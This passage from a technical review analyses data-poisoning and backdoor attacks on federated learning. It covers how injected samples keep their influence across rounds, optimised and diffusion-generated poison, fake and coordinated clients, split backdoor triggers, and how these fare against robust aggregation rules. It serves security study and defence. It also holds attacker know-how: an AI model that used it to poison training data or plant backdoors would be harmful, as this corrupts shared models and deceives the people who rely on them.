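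An attacker who can only add data can get the same weight without misreporting the number of samples. If the attacker stores two additional copies of each of the 600 pictures, the client has 1,800 samples and truthfully reports that number. It also takes three times as many training steps. Wu and colleagues propose a check that estimates the number of samples from the size of the update and the average gradient, which in effect counts the steps. This check might expose a false report, but a client with duplicated data has taken the additional steps.

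*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) tests how the amount of poisoned data on a client affects its update. Its attackers pool the genuine data of all compromised clients, change the labels, and make further samples by adding random noise to the existing ones. Each compromised client then trains on this large set instead of its own data, so the attack replaces data rather than injecting it. On a collection of handwritten characters, a larger poisoned set consistently produced a larger update, and the resulting model had a higher loss. But when fewer than 1% of clients were compromised, even a poisoned set 1,000 times the size of an average client's dataset made a negligible difference to the final global model's accuracy on the handwriting data and on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that limiting the size of local datasets would be an effective defence against attacks on general accuracy.

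### What remains in later rounds

After the server averages in a poisoned update, the honest clients start their next round from the altered model. Their data still fits the old behaviour, so their updates tend to pull the model back towards it.

A simple example shows how quickly the effect can fade. Suppose the attacker's client takes part once and moves the global model a distance $d$ away from the honest clients' optimum, and each later round of honest training removes a tenth of the remaining distance. About 35% of the shift remains after 10 rounds, 12% after 20, and 0.5% after 50. If the client comes back after every ten such rounds and causes the same shift each time, the distance settles into a cycle between about $0.5d$ and $1.5d$. The rate of a tenth is arbitrary, and a real network has no single optimum, so the example shows only the general pattern.

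The shared model can recover from injected samples during rounds in which only honest clients take part. This matters most for phones that take part only once. An organisation that takes part in every round contributes its injected samples every time, so there are no such rounds. A poisoned update in one of the last rounds also leaves honest clients little opportunity to undo it before the developer releases the model.

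*Back to the Drawing Board* warns that the impact of poisoning the data only once, before training starts, may quickly fade. That is plausible for a client that soon leaves the federation. But if the injected samples stay in a client's storage, the client trains on them again whenever the server selects it, with no further action by the attacker. Honest clients also correct only what their own data covers. If none of it contains a backdoor's trigger, their updates do not directly counteract the backdoor, though they may disturb it by changing parameters it depends on.

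### Choosing samples for the greatest damage

These calculations concern the weight of the injected samples, but an attacker can also look for samples that do more harm at the same weight. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, treat this as a two-level problem. The outer problem is to choose the data, and the inner problem is ordinary training on that data.

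They study federated multi-task learning, in which each client (or node, as they call it) has its own model instead of sharing a global one. The models are linear, with a weight vector $w_\ell$ for node $\ell$, and a matrix $\Omega$ describes how the nodes' models are related. Related nodes influence each other during training. The attacker adds a set $\hat D_s$ to each source node $s$ in order to raise the loss of a group of target nodes on their clean data $D_t$:

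$$\max_{\{\hat D_s\}} \; \sum_{t \in \text{targets}} \mathcal{L}_t(D_t, w_t)$$

where the weight vectors, collected in a matrix $W$, come from the training problem

$$\min_{W,\Omega} \; \sum_{\ell} \frac{\mathcal{L}_\ell(D_\ell', w_\ell)}{|D_\ell'|} + \lambda_1 \operatorname{tr}(W\Omega W^\top) + \lambda_2 \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

Here $D_\ell'$ is all the data that node $\ell$ trains on, clean and injected together, and $|D_\ell'|$ is its number of samples. The $\lambda_1$ term links the models of related nodes, and the $\lambda_2$ term keeps the weights small. Sun and colleagues write the training problem in its dual form, which is easier to distribute over the nodes. The training problem divides each node's loss by its number of samples, so a node does not gain influence simply by holding more data.

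The attack improves the injected samples gradually because no direct formula gives their effect on the targets' loss. It starts from random samples and updates the models on the clean and injected data together. It then estimates how a small change in each injected sample would affect the targets' loss, and changes the sample in the direction that raises the loss. The labels stay the same, and the samples' features must stay within a fixed range. The attack repeats these steps until the result stops improving.

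The estimate for a sample on node $s$ and a target $t$ includes the matrix entry $\Omega(t,s)$. If that entry is zero, the sample cannot affect the target. The estimate also uses the target's own clean samples, which an outsider would not normally have in federated learning, so the results apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

Sun and colleagues distinguish three attacks by where the injected data goes:

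- In a direct attack, the attacker adds data to the target nodes themselves.
- In an indirect attack, the attacker adds data only to other nodes and relies on the links between the models.
- In a hybrid attack, the attacker adds data to both. In the experiments, they drew the source nodes at random from all nodes.

Experiments with these attacks used four datasets. The first has endoscopy images divided among six simulated clinics, and the models detect lesions. The second has motion-sensor readings from the phones of 30 people, and the models distinguish sitting from other activities. The third has radar measurements from 29 regions, some of which show landmines. The fourth has medical measurements from 42 patients with Parkinson's disease, and the models predict two symptom scores. In each case, half of the nodes were targets, the attacker used as many source nodes as targets, and the data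 injected into each source node equaled 20% of its clean data. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first three rows are classification error rates in percent, and the last two are root mean squared errors.

| Data | No attack | Random direct | Optimised direct | Optimised indirect | Optimised hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endoscopy | 6.9% | 7.7% | 28.6% | 7.3% | 16.2% |
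| Human activity | 2.6% | 3.3% | 29.4% | 3.4% | 17.8% |
| Landmines | 5.7% | 6.0% | 13.6% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Parkinson's, total score | 6.3 | 13.7 | 44.9 | 7.8 | 22.0 |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 4.1 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 6.9 | 17.0 |

The choice of samples made a large difference in the direct attacks. On the human-activity data, random samples raised the error by less than one percentage point, while the same number of optimised samples raised it by almost 27 points. Random samples did much more damage on the Parkinson's data, where they more than doubled both errors. The squared loss used there may explain this, since it grows without limit as a prediction moves away from the label, which gives extreme samples a strong influence on the model.

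These direct attacks avoid most of the dilution under FedAvg. Each target has its own model, and injected samples equal to 20% of the clean data make up one sixth of the samples used to compute that model's loss. In the FedAvg example, 100 pictures were also one sixth of a client's data, but only 0.2% of the data used to train the global model. The 29% error on the human-activity data therefore can't be used to predict what the same number of samples would do to a model shared by 100 clients.

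The indirect attacks are more relevant to how poisoned data spreads, and they had much weaker effects. The clearest increase in classification error was on the landmine data, from 5.7% to 7.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation between the landmine targets and the nodes that held the injected data. In the endoscopy data the correlations were low, and each clinic could learn a good classifier without help from the others. This explanation fits the form of the attack, where $\Omega(t,s)$ sets how much a sample on one node can affect another. The Parkinson's results fit less well. Sun and colleagues describe the Parkinson's nodes as not closely correlated, yet the indirect attack raised the error on the motor score by about two thirds, compared with less than a third on the landmine data. The motor score also varied more between runs, so the comparison isn't decisive.

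The hybrid results lie roughly halfway between the direct and indirect ones. This is to be expected if the two kinds of injection simply add up, because about half of the randomly drawn source nodes would be targets.

The team also varied the amount of injected data from 5% to 40% of the clean data. More injected data generally caused more damage, but on one dataset the classification error decreased slightly once the amount passed 10%. They suggest this happened because the attack maximises the loss on training data, while the error is measured on separate test data.

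It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks. The attack relies on linear models and simple losses, for which it can estimate the trained model's response with fairly little computation. *Back to the Drawing Board* calls the work "orthogonal" to its own study of a shared model, because each node in the attack's setting learns a different task. It also cites an experiment with another optimisation method, which traces a sample's effect back through the training steps. That method took about ten days to produce poisoned samples for part of a handwritten-digit dataset, and the samples were ineffective.

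The alternative in *Back to the Drawing Board* requires much less computation. The attacker trains a substitute for the global model on whatever genuine data is available, then gives each picture the label to which the substitute assigns the lowest probability. This label produces a strong gradient for the same reason the truck's false label did. Whether this method worked better than a fixed rule for swapping labels depended on the dataset.

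### Samples from generative models

An attacker who needs new samples can also generate them. Early work used the generative adversarial networks (GANs) mentioned above. One method, PoisonGAN, makes realistic imitations of a client's data, which increase the size of the dataset before the attacker changes the labels. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, consider it a way to enlarge the data for another attack rather than an attack in its own right. (Wei Sun led this work and the later work on PCDM. Gan Sun led the multi-task study.)

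VagueGAN, the method of Sun, Gao and colleagues, is designed to generate poor pictures. The pictures keep the original labels and the general characteristics of the client's data, but they are vague and noisy, so a model learns less from them or learns the wrong features. Unlike an attack on particular labels, this affects all classes at once. The generated pictures replace the client's genuine data, and the researchers kept the set the same size only to make the comparison with other attacks fair. Under the definition of data injection, this is a replacement, though an attacker could add the same pictures to a client's data instead.

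In *PCDM* (May 2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced an attack that uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures in stages and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. They simulated 100 clients over 200 rounds. In each round, 20 randomly selected clients made five passes over their local data. Each malicious client trained on generated pictures instead of its own, with labels copied from the genuine pictures. The server gave the clients equal weight. They used CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and two simpler collections of small grey pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

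The table gives the global model's accuracy in percent, with the share of malicious clients in brackets.

| Data | No attack | PCDM (5%) | PCDM (30%) | VagueGAN (30%) | Label flipping (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, i.i.d. | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, non-i.i.d. | 98.4 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, i.i.d. | 88.0 | 87.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
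| Fashion-MNIST, non-i.i.d. | 87.3 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, i.i.d. | 76.3 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10, non-i.i.d. | 73.6 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100, i.i.d. | 55.7 | 52.1 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100, non-i.i.d. | 53.4 | 49.7 | 37.2 | 35.1 | 41.4 |

The damage is modest on the easier tasks. With 30% of clients malicious, PCDM lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4.6 points with i.i.d. data and 7.3 with non-i.i.d. data, and on CIFAR-100 it fell by 18.4 and 16.2 points respectively. With 5% of clients malicious, the loss was at most 3.7 points on any dataset.

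The results reported by Sun, Chen and colleagues don't fully support their claim that PCDM is consistently more effective than earlier attacks. VagueGAN did more damage than PCDM in several of the CIFAR-100 tests, including the non-i.i.d. one with 30% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data and 30% malicious clients, PCDM beat plain label flipping by only 1.2 points. The results don't include how much accuracy varies between runs, so differences this small are hard to interpret. PoisonGAN also added little to label flipping in these tests, and on CIFAR-100 with i.i.d. data and 30% malicious clients it did slightly less damage than label flipping alone. Sun, Chen and colleagues claim stealth as PCDM's main advantage, because its updates looked more like honest ones than those from earlier attacks did.

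In a test with a larger network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell less than it had with the smaller network. With 30% malicious clients and ordinary averaging, it fell from 66.0% to 55.3%, a loss of 10.7 points, compared with 18.4 and 16.2 for the smaller network. On CIFAR-10, the larger network's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.7%.

Part of the damage may come from the loss of genuine data, since the federation loses 30% of its real training data when 30% of clients replace their pictures. Sun, Chen and colleagues partly checked this by using an ordinary diffusion model, without the changes that make the pictures harmful. Its pictures had little effect on most datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. They attributed the drop to how little data each client has. With 50,000 training pictures divided among 100 clients, each has about 500 pictures for 100 classes, which is very little for training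 a generator.

A phone may not be able to carry out the attack. Training the generator and producing 3,000 pictures took about three to four minutes, compared with 19 to 24 minutes for the ordinary diffusion model, but this was on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. According to the paper, an attacker could train the generator on a powerful machine and then distribute it to the compromised clients.

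The same pictures would probably do less harm if clients added them to their genuine data instead of replacing it. Suppose 30 of 100 equally large clients each add a generated set as large as their genuine one. After one step, the generated pictures have 15% of the weight if all clients count equally and 23% under FedAvg, compared with 30% when they replace the genuine data. The federation also keeps all its genuine pictures. PCDM's experiments do not include this case.

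## What it means to control several clients

Hasan writes that a malicious client that injects tainted data may end up "gaining control over multiple clients' local models", but does not explain how. This could mean that the attacker already controls several clients and injects samples at each of them, or that the attacker controls one client and the injected samples somehow spread to the others.

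### Influence through the global model

Clients in federated learning don't send anything to one another, so a sample injected at one client can affect another client's local model only through the global model. An honest client starts each round from parameters that the attacker helped set, but it then trains on its own data.

The quadratic loss from the previous section gives an idea of how much of the attacker's effect survives this training. A client with 500 pictures takes 50 steps per round. At a learning rate of 0.05, those steps cover 92% of the distance to the client's own best model, so about 8% of any shift in the starting point remains in the local model the client sends back. More may remain if the shift is a backdoor and the client's data doesn't contain its trigger.

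An honest client may send back a local model with the backdoor nearly intact, but the attacker only influences that client and doesn't control it. An attacker who controls a client can decide what it trains on or sends, and can change that decision in the next round, which isn't possible from another client. Every selected client also receives the same global model, so the attacker can't steer one honest client without affecting the others. If this influence counted as control, every honest client would also control all the others, since its updates reach them in the same way.

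Honest clients can also weaken an attack. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tried to make a shared model classify selected writers' sevens as ones, while honest clients held correctly labelled sevens from the same writers. The attackers sent scaled updates, so this was model poisoning. The attack became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. They explain that a model of fixed size then has more exceptions to learn, and that honest clients can correct the model with their own samples. Gan Sun's indirect attacks on linked models, described in the previous section, also had mostly weak effects on clients that held no injected data.

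The influence could grow if the model's output enters honest clients' data. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a text model suggest a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". If people accept the suggestion, their phones may store it as their own text and train on it later. This is speculative, and users would still decide whether to accept the suggestion.

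### Degrees of control

An attacker who does control clients may control more or less of what they do.

| What the attacker can do | Attacks this allows | What the attacker cannot change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply data that the client collects | Data injection only | Existing samples, the training program, the update |
| Edit the client's stored data | Any data poisoning, including injection, deletion and label flipping | The training program, the update |
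| Run the client's software | Data poisoning and model poisoning | The server, other clients |
| Create fake clients | Data poisoning and model poisoning, at as many clients as the server admits | The server, genuine clients |

An attacker who can only supply data has to use injection. Attackers who can do more than supply data have other options but might still choose injection, for instance because the server checks that clients run the prescribed program.

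The weakest form of control may be the easiest to extend to many clients. If a photo application trains on saved pictures, someone who circulates a picture that thousands of its users save to their phones has planted a sample on thousands of clients. Taking over the software on the same phones would require a separate break-in for each one, unless they share a flaw. But the person who circulates the picture can't choose which clients save it, and normally doesn't learn when they train.

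Most experiments with several attackers assume that the attacker runs the client's software. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standardised tests for backdoor attacks, lets the attacker alter every training batch and change the learning rate, the number of passes and the loss. An attacker who could only add samples would probably do worse than its results suggest.

### Compromised and fake clients

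An attacker can gain control of several clients by taking over genuine ones or registering fake ones. Cao and Gong (2022) argue in *MPAF* that fake clients are much cheaper. To compromise a genuine phone, the attacker has to get past its anti-malware software or pay for access to an already compromised one, and must then avoid detection. Fake clients need only a phone emulator, and one computer can run many copies of it. The attacker also has full control of each emulated phone.

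This comparison is about phones. A consortium of ten hospitals presumably knows its members, so an attacker would find it hard to add a fake eleventh and may have to compromise a genuine member instead.

Fake clients normally hold no genuine data. This hinders an attacker who wants realistic samples, although public or generated data may be good enough. Cao and Gong's fake clients avoid this problem by sending scaled updates that pull the global model towards an arbitrary bad model. This attack is model poisoning and requires no training data, so the damage they report doesn't show what fake clients could do by data injection.

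Fake clients also enlarge the federation, whereas compromised clients were already part of it. If ten of 100 clients with 500 pictures each replace their pictures with invented ones, 10% of the federation's data is invented. If ten fake clients with 500 pictures each join 100 genuine clients, the invented share is 5,000 of 55,000 pictures, or 9.1%. But fake clients may take part more often than genuine ones, because an emulator can always report that it is idle, charging and on wi-fi. If only half of the genuine clients are available, the ten fake ones make up a sixth of the pool the server selects from.

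### Ten attackers among a hundred clients

Suppose an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients in the running example and adds 100 pictures to each. The injected pictures are 1,000 of 51,000, or about 2% of the data, ten times the share from a single client. If the ten clients instead hold only invented pictures, 500 each, the share is 10%.

The number of attackers in a round varies, because the server draws ten clients at random. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues point out that this number follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the probability of drawing exactly $j$ of them is

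$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{10}{j}\binom{90}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The table gives these probabilities and the share of poisoned pictures in the round's data.

| Attackers in the round | Probability | Share if each adds 100 pictures | Share if all their pictures are invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 30% |
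| 4 | 0.76% | 7.4% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 6 or more | 0.003% | 10.7% or more | 60% or more |

At least one of the attacker's clients takes part in about 67% of rounds, compared with 10% for an attacker who holds a single client. Six or more, a majority of the clients in the round, take part in only about three rounds in 100,000. The chance of this happening at least once in 2,000 rounds is about 6%.

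The global model therefore gets much less time to recover. With one compromised client, the chance that ten given consecutive rounds include only honest clients is 35%. With ten compromised clients, it is less than 2 in 100,000. In the fading example from the previous section, where honest training removes a tenth of the shift in each round, one randomly selected attacker keeps the global model a distance $d$ from the honest optimum on average, and ten attackers keep it $10d$ away. The typical fluctuation falls from about 70% of the average distance to about 20%, so the damage is steadier as well as larger. In a real network, the distance would not keep growing in proportion to the number of attackers, but the damage should still be steadier.

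It is less clear whether the irregular timing itself matters. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues compared random selection with a fixed schedule that had the same average number of attackers, using 3,383 clients with 30 per round. The schedule placed one attacker in every round or every tenth round, and it worked only slightly better for the attacker. But each attacker scaled its update to replace the whole global model, so one attacker in a round could be enough. The effect of injected samples has to build up over many rounds, so it may be more sensitive to gaps.

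### What coordination adds

The arithmetic so far covers only the number of clients, not whether they share a goal. Suppose a federation holds four correctly labelled copies of a truck picture, and six attackers each add one copy with a false label. If three attackers choose "car" and three choose "bird", a model that fits the copies as closely as possible gives "truck" 40% and the other two labels 30% each, so it still classifies the picture as a truck. If all six choose "car", that label gets 60% and the model classifies the picture as a car.

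Ten updates of equal length that point in the same direction add up to ten times the length of one. If their directions are unrelated, the sum is typically only about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as long. Cao and Gong suspect that two simpler attacks by fake clients had little effect against robust aggregation because they lacked consistency. One of these attacks sent random noise, so the shifts it caused in different rounds could cancel out.

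An attacker can keep the compromised clients' updates similar by having them all train on the same data. Dao and colleagues compared compromised clients that shared a dataset with ones that each had their own, and found that the choice strongly affected two methods for making backdoors last longer. When the datasets differed, the updates tended to point in different directions, and the methods protected different parts of the model on each client. In data injection, the attacker can give all compromised clients the same samples in advance, so the clients don't need to communicate with each other afterward.

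Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, write that a substantial fraction of clients acting together could "easily guide the global model to any desired objective". This claim is plausible if the clients can send any update they like, but it is too strong if they can only inject data, because the prescribed program still computes their updates and their genuine samples still contribute to them.

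Coordination can also mean dividing a task among the clients. The best-known example is the distributed backdoor attack.

### A trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) split a backdoor's trigger into four pieces, such as four small bars near the corner of a picture. Each of four compromised clients put only its own piece on some of its training pictures and gave those pictures the attacker's chosen label. No client trained on the complete trigger, but the attacker used it on the finished model.

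The split attack did better than one client with the complete trigger on loan records and three image collections. In one version, the attackers took part once each and multiplied their updates by 100. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still worked on 89% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 21% for the complete trigger. In another version, the attackers took part in every round without scaling their updates. Even against FoolsGold, a robust aggregation rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates repeatedly resemble one another, this version of the split attack reached a success rate of 91.55% on MNIST by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

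This was not data injection in the strict sense, because the attackers marked existing pictures instead of adding new ones and also changed the training settings. On MNIST, they made ten passes over their data, while honest clients made one.

The comparison also used four clients for the split attack and only one for the complete trigger. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of trigger pixels about equal, but four clients submit four updates, which together carry four times the weight of one. In explaining the FoolsGold result, they note that FoolsGold gave each of the four attackers less weight than the single attacker, but that their combined weight could still be larger.

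Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. They simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and compared one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers who each had the complete trigger, and four who each had one piece. Going from one attacker to four, or to 14 in some tests, raised the backdoor's success rate in every run, with average increases of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points across tests. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same chance to tune their training.

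They also repeated the version in which each attacker takes part once with a scaled update. After 100 more rounds with only honest clients, the split trigger did 8.5 points better than one attacker who had taken part once, which agrees with the original finding. Four attackers with the complete trigger did 22.8 points better. A single attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four. So most of the benefit of controlling several clients came from taking part several times. An organisation that takes part in every round can do that with one client, but an attacker on randomly selected phones needs more clients to take part as often.

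Random selection also makes it hard to bring the pieces of the trigger together. With four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, all four take part at once in only about one round in 19,000. In the original experiments with unscaled updates, the researchers placed all the attackers in every round. Dao and colleagues used random selection, with ten compromised clients among 100 and equal weights. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger worked on 37.8% of test pictures in the last 30 rounds of the attack, compared with 58.2% for a complete trigger. On handwritten characters, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. They attribute the gap to the lack of synchronisation, and found that the split attack improved when they made the attackers take part together. Another reason may be that a client with one piece of the trigger trains on fewer trigger pixels.

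Some runs by Lian and colleagues are closer to pure data poisoning. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attackers made two passes over their data, like the other clients, and didn't scale their updates. A small convolutional network failed to learn the split backdoor in 12 of 20 runs. With four or six passes, it learned the backdoor in at least 80% of runs. An attacker who can only add data can't increase the number of passes, so splitting the trigger looks like a poor choice for data injection on such networks.

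The pieces also don't seem to combine as the original work suggested. Xie and colleagues show a digit that the model misread only when all four pieces were present, but Lian and colleagues found no model that required all four. In their main experiment, split training in effect taught the model several weaker backdoors. The most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the complete trigger's success after split training, compared with 19% when the clients had trained on the complete trigger.

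Xie and colleagues found that the split attack worked badly with the pieces in the four corners of the picture, but Lian and colleagues found that this arrangement worked better than the complete trigger in every run on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues' attackers did not scale their updates in these tests, which may explain the difference.

### Treating several attackers as one

In *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023) argue that attackers have to coordinate to produce a false model, so one can assume a single attacker "without loss of generality". They use "data injection" to mean sending a mixture of an honest local model and a false one trained beforehand, which this report calls model poisoning. In their setup, all clients take part in every round, and the server averages their local models.

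Under plain averaging, the argument is correct up to a point. Let $C$ be the set of compromised clients. Their joint contribution to the global model is

$$\sum_{k\in C} p_k\Delta_k = P\,\bar\Delta, \qquad P=\sum_{k\in C}p_k, \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k\in C}p_k\Delta_k$$

A single client with weight $P$ that sent $\bar\Delta$ would have the same effect, but a single client doesn't normally have that weight. An attacker who can write updates can make up for this by sending a larger update. In data injection, the attacker has to accept whatever update the training program computes, and whether one client can have the same effect as ten depends on how the server averages. The table compares 1,000 injected pictures on one client with 100 on each of ten, using the same calculation as in the previous section. All 100 clients take part, and each starts with 500 genuine pictures.

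| Rule | 1,000 pictures on one client | 100 pictures on each of ten clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, one step | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Equal weights, one step | 0.67% | 1.7% |
| FedAvg, equal number of passes | 5.6% | 2.3% |

The two attacks are equivalent only in the first row. Equal weights favour the attacker with ten clients, because a larger dataset doesn't raise a client's weight. With FedAvg and an equal number of passes, a single client has more effect because it also takes more steps. The 5.6% figure is probably an overestimate, though, for the reasons given earlier.

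When the server selects clients at random, the equivalence fails even for FedAvg with one step. The single client with 1,000 injected pictures supplies a sixth of the data when selected, but is absent from 90% of rounds. With ten clients, each supplies about 2% of the data when selected, and all ten are absent from about a third of rounds. The average shares over all rounds are similar, at 1.7% and 1.9%, but the global model has long periods to recover only in the first case.

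Two attackers with different aims may inject data into the same federation without coordinating or even knowing of each other. Lian and colleagues describe attacks in which different clients teach the model different triggers with different target labels, and note that these compete for the same capacity in the model. A threat model that assumes one attacker with a single aim would not represent such attacks well.

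The assumption also fails when the server compares clients with one another, as in the defence proposed by Shalom and colleagues. For each client, the server takes the median of the other clients' changes to each parameter and measures how far the client's own change is from that median. Suppose there are five clients, and that honest ones leave a parameter unchanged while attackers raise it by 1. With one attacker, the median of the others is always 0, so honest clients score 0 and the attacker scores 1. With two attackers, an honest client is compared with changes of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their median is 0.5 by the usual convention, so the honest client scores 0.5, while each attacker still scores 1. Two of five is still a minority, which the method allows, but the simulations include only one attacker among 5, 10 or 20 clients.

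Several attackers can also make each other's updates look normal. Krum, a robust aggregation rule, keeps the update closest to its neighbours. When Dao and colleagues had all compromised clients send scaled updates in a single round, those updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum tended to select them. A lone attacker's update would have had no such neighbours. The backdoor worked on 75.8% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 5.1% for unscaled attacks under random selection. On handwritten characters, the same scaled attack succeeded in only 0.6% of cases.

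## How many clients an attack needs and how many an attacker could hold

An attacker might control one phone in a million or one hospital in five, though ten clients in 100 is a convenient number for calculations. Several experiments vary the number of malicious clients, which gives some idea of how many an attack needs. The number an attacker could obtain depends mostly on cost, and the published figures are based on judgement.

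### Flipped labels on up to half of the clients

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly and at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server selected five clients. Each made one training pass over its data, and the server averaged the five resulting models with equal weights. Between one and 25 of the 50 clients were malicious. These clients relabelled all their pictures of one class as another, for example dogs as cats, and otherwise trained normally.

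The table shows how many percentage points of recall the model lost on the attacked class, averaged over ten runs. Recall is the share of that class's test pictures that the model labels correctly.

| Relabelling | 2% malicious | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane as bird | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile as truck | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
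| Dog as cat | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser as dress | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Coat as shirt | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt as T-shirt | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

A single malicious client (2% of clients) had almost no effect. Five (10%) lowered accuracy on the attacked class by 2 to 16 points. With 20 (40%), the model no longer recognised any dogs, although its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test pictures and the clean model recognised 69.2% of them, so losing them all should by itself have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The actual drop was smaller, so accuracy on the other classes must have improved. The class most likely to have gained is "cat", because a model that labels more pictures as cats also gets more real cats right. An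 operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily underestimate such an attack.

Tolpegin and colleagues also checked whether classes that a clean model often confuses are easier to attack. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet the airplane attack did the most damage on CIFAR-10 at four of the seven shares of malicious clients. They conclude that an attacker may find it hard to pick the most vulnerable pair. But two of the four cases, at 40% and 50%, are weak evidence because the dog attack had already reduced recall to zero and couldn't do any more damage.

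The attack's effect depended heavily on when the malicious clients took part. When they took part only before round 75, the model recovered quickly and ended with roughly the same recall as a clean one, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 more rounds. When they took part only from round 75 onwards, recall changed sharply with the number of malicious clients in each round. Three or four more malicious clients than in the previous round could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and it rose again just as fast when they left.

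The last round has a large effect on the finished model. With 10% of clients malicious, about 42% of rounds include at least one of them. When the final round included one, recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when it didn't. The gap was largest for the coat attack, where recall was 51.5% with a malicious client in the final round and 89.6% without one.

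An attacker can improve these odds by being available when honest clients are not, for instance by keeping phones on a charger during the day. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client. With at least 10% of clients malicious, recall could then fall by more than 20 points. But at the 90% setting, five malicious clients would fill about four and a half of the five places in an average round, so the attacker would nearly have taken over the training. With fewer than 10% malicious, availability made little difference because there were too few malicious clients to fill a round.

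### From flipped labels to injected samples

Label flipping replaces correct labels, while injection leaves them in place. Suppose a fraction $m$ of equally large clients relabels all its dogs. The federation then holds false and correct labels in the ratio $m/(1-m)$. If the same clients instead add $b$ falsely labelled copies of each dog they hold, the ratio is $mb$. The two are equal when

$$b = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

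which is 1.1 copies per dog if 10% of clients are malicious and 1.7 if 40% are. By this count, injection needs the same number of clients and only slightly more false samples.

Data injection probably needs more malicious clients than label flipping. With 40% of clients flipping labels, three correctly labelled dogs remain for every two mislabelled ones, so a model fitted to the pooled data should still lean towards "dog". In the experiment, the federated model never classified a dog as "dog". One likely reason is that the malicious clients had no pictures labelled "dog" left, so their training lowered the score for "dog" on every picture they saw. Clients that inject samples still train on their correctly labelled dogs, which works against this effect. The results for label flipping may therefore overstate what the same number of injecting clients could do with a similar amount of false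 data.

The results on timing should carry over better because they depend on what honest clients do after the attackers leave, and honest clients have many examples of dogs in either case.

Later experiments with data-only attacks also give no sign that each malicious client adds a fixed amount of damage. In the PCDM tests with i.i.d. data, raising the share of malicious clients sixfold, from 5% to 30%, about doubled the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and increased it fivefold on CIFAR-100. Those attacks were meant to lower accuracy on all classes, so the figures can't be compared directly with the loss of recall on one class.

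### A thousand copies on one client

An attacker who injects samples can add pictures the client doesn't already hold, and might hope to make up for controlling few clients by adding many samples. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, with one attacker among ten clients, all of which took part in every round. The attacker wanted the global model to misclassify one Fashion-MNIST picture, and added copies of it with the desired false label to its own data, which is data injection in the strict sense. The copies were identical in one version, and each had a little random noise in the other.

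Even 1,000 copies did not produce the intended error in the global model, and Bhagoji and colleagues call the attack "completely ineffective". But they cite an experiment in centralised training where around 50 added samples were enough. In their 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues cite the failed attack against the usual account of dirty-label poisoning, since it suggests that averaging can dilute the poisoned signal.

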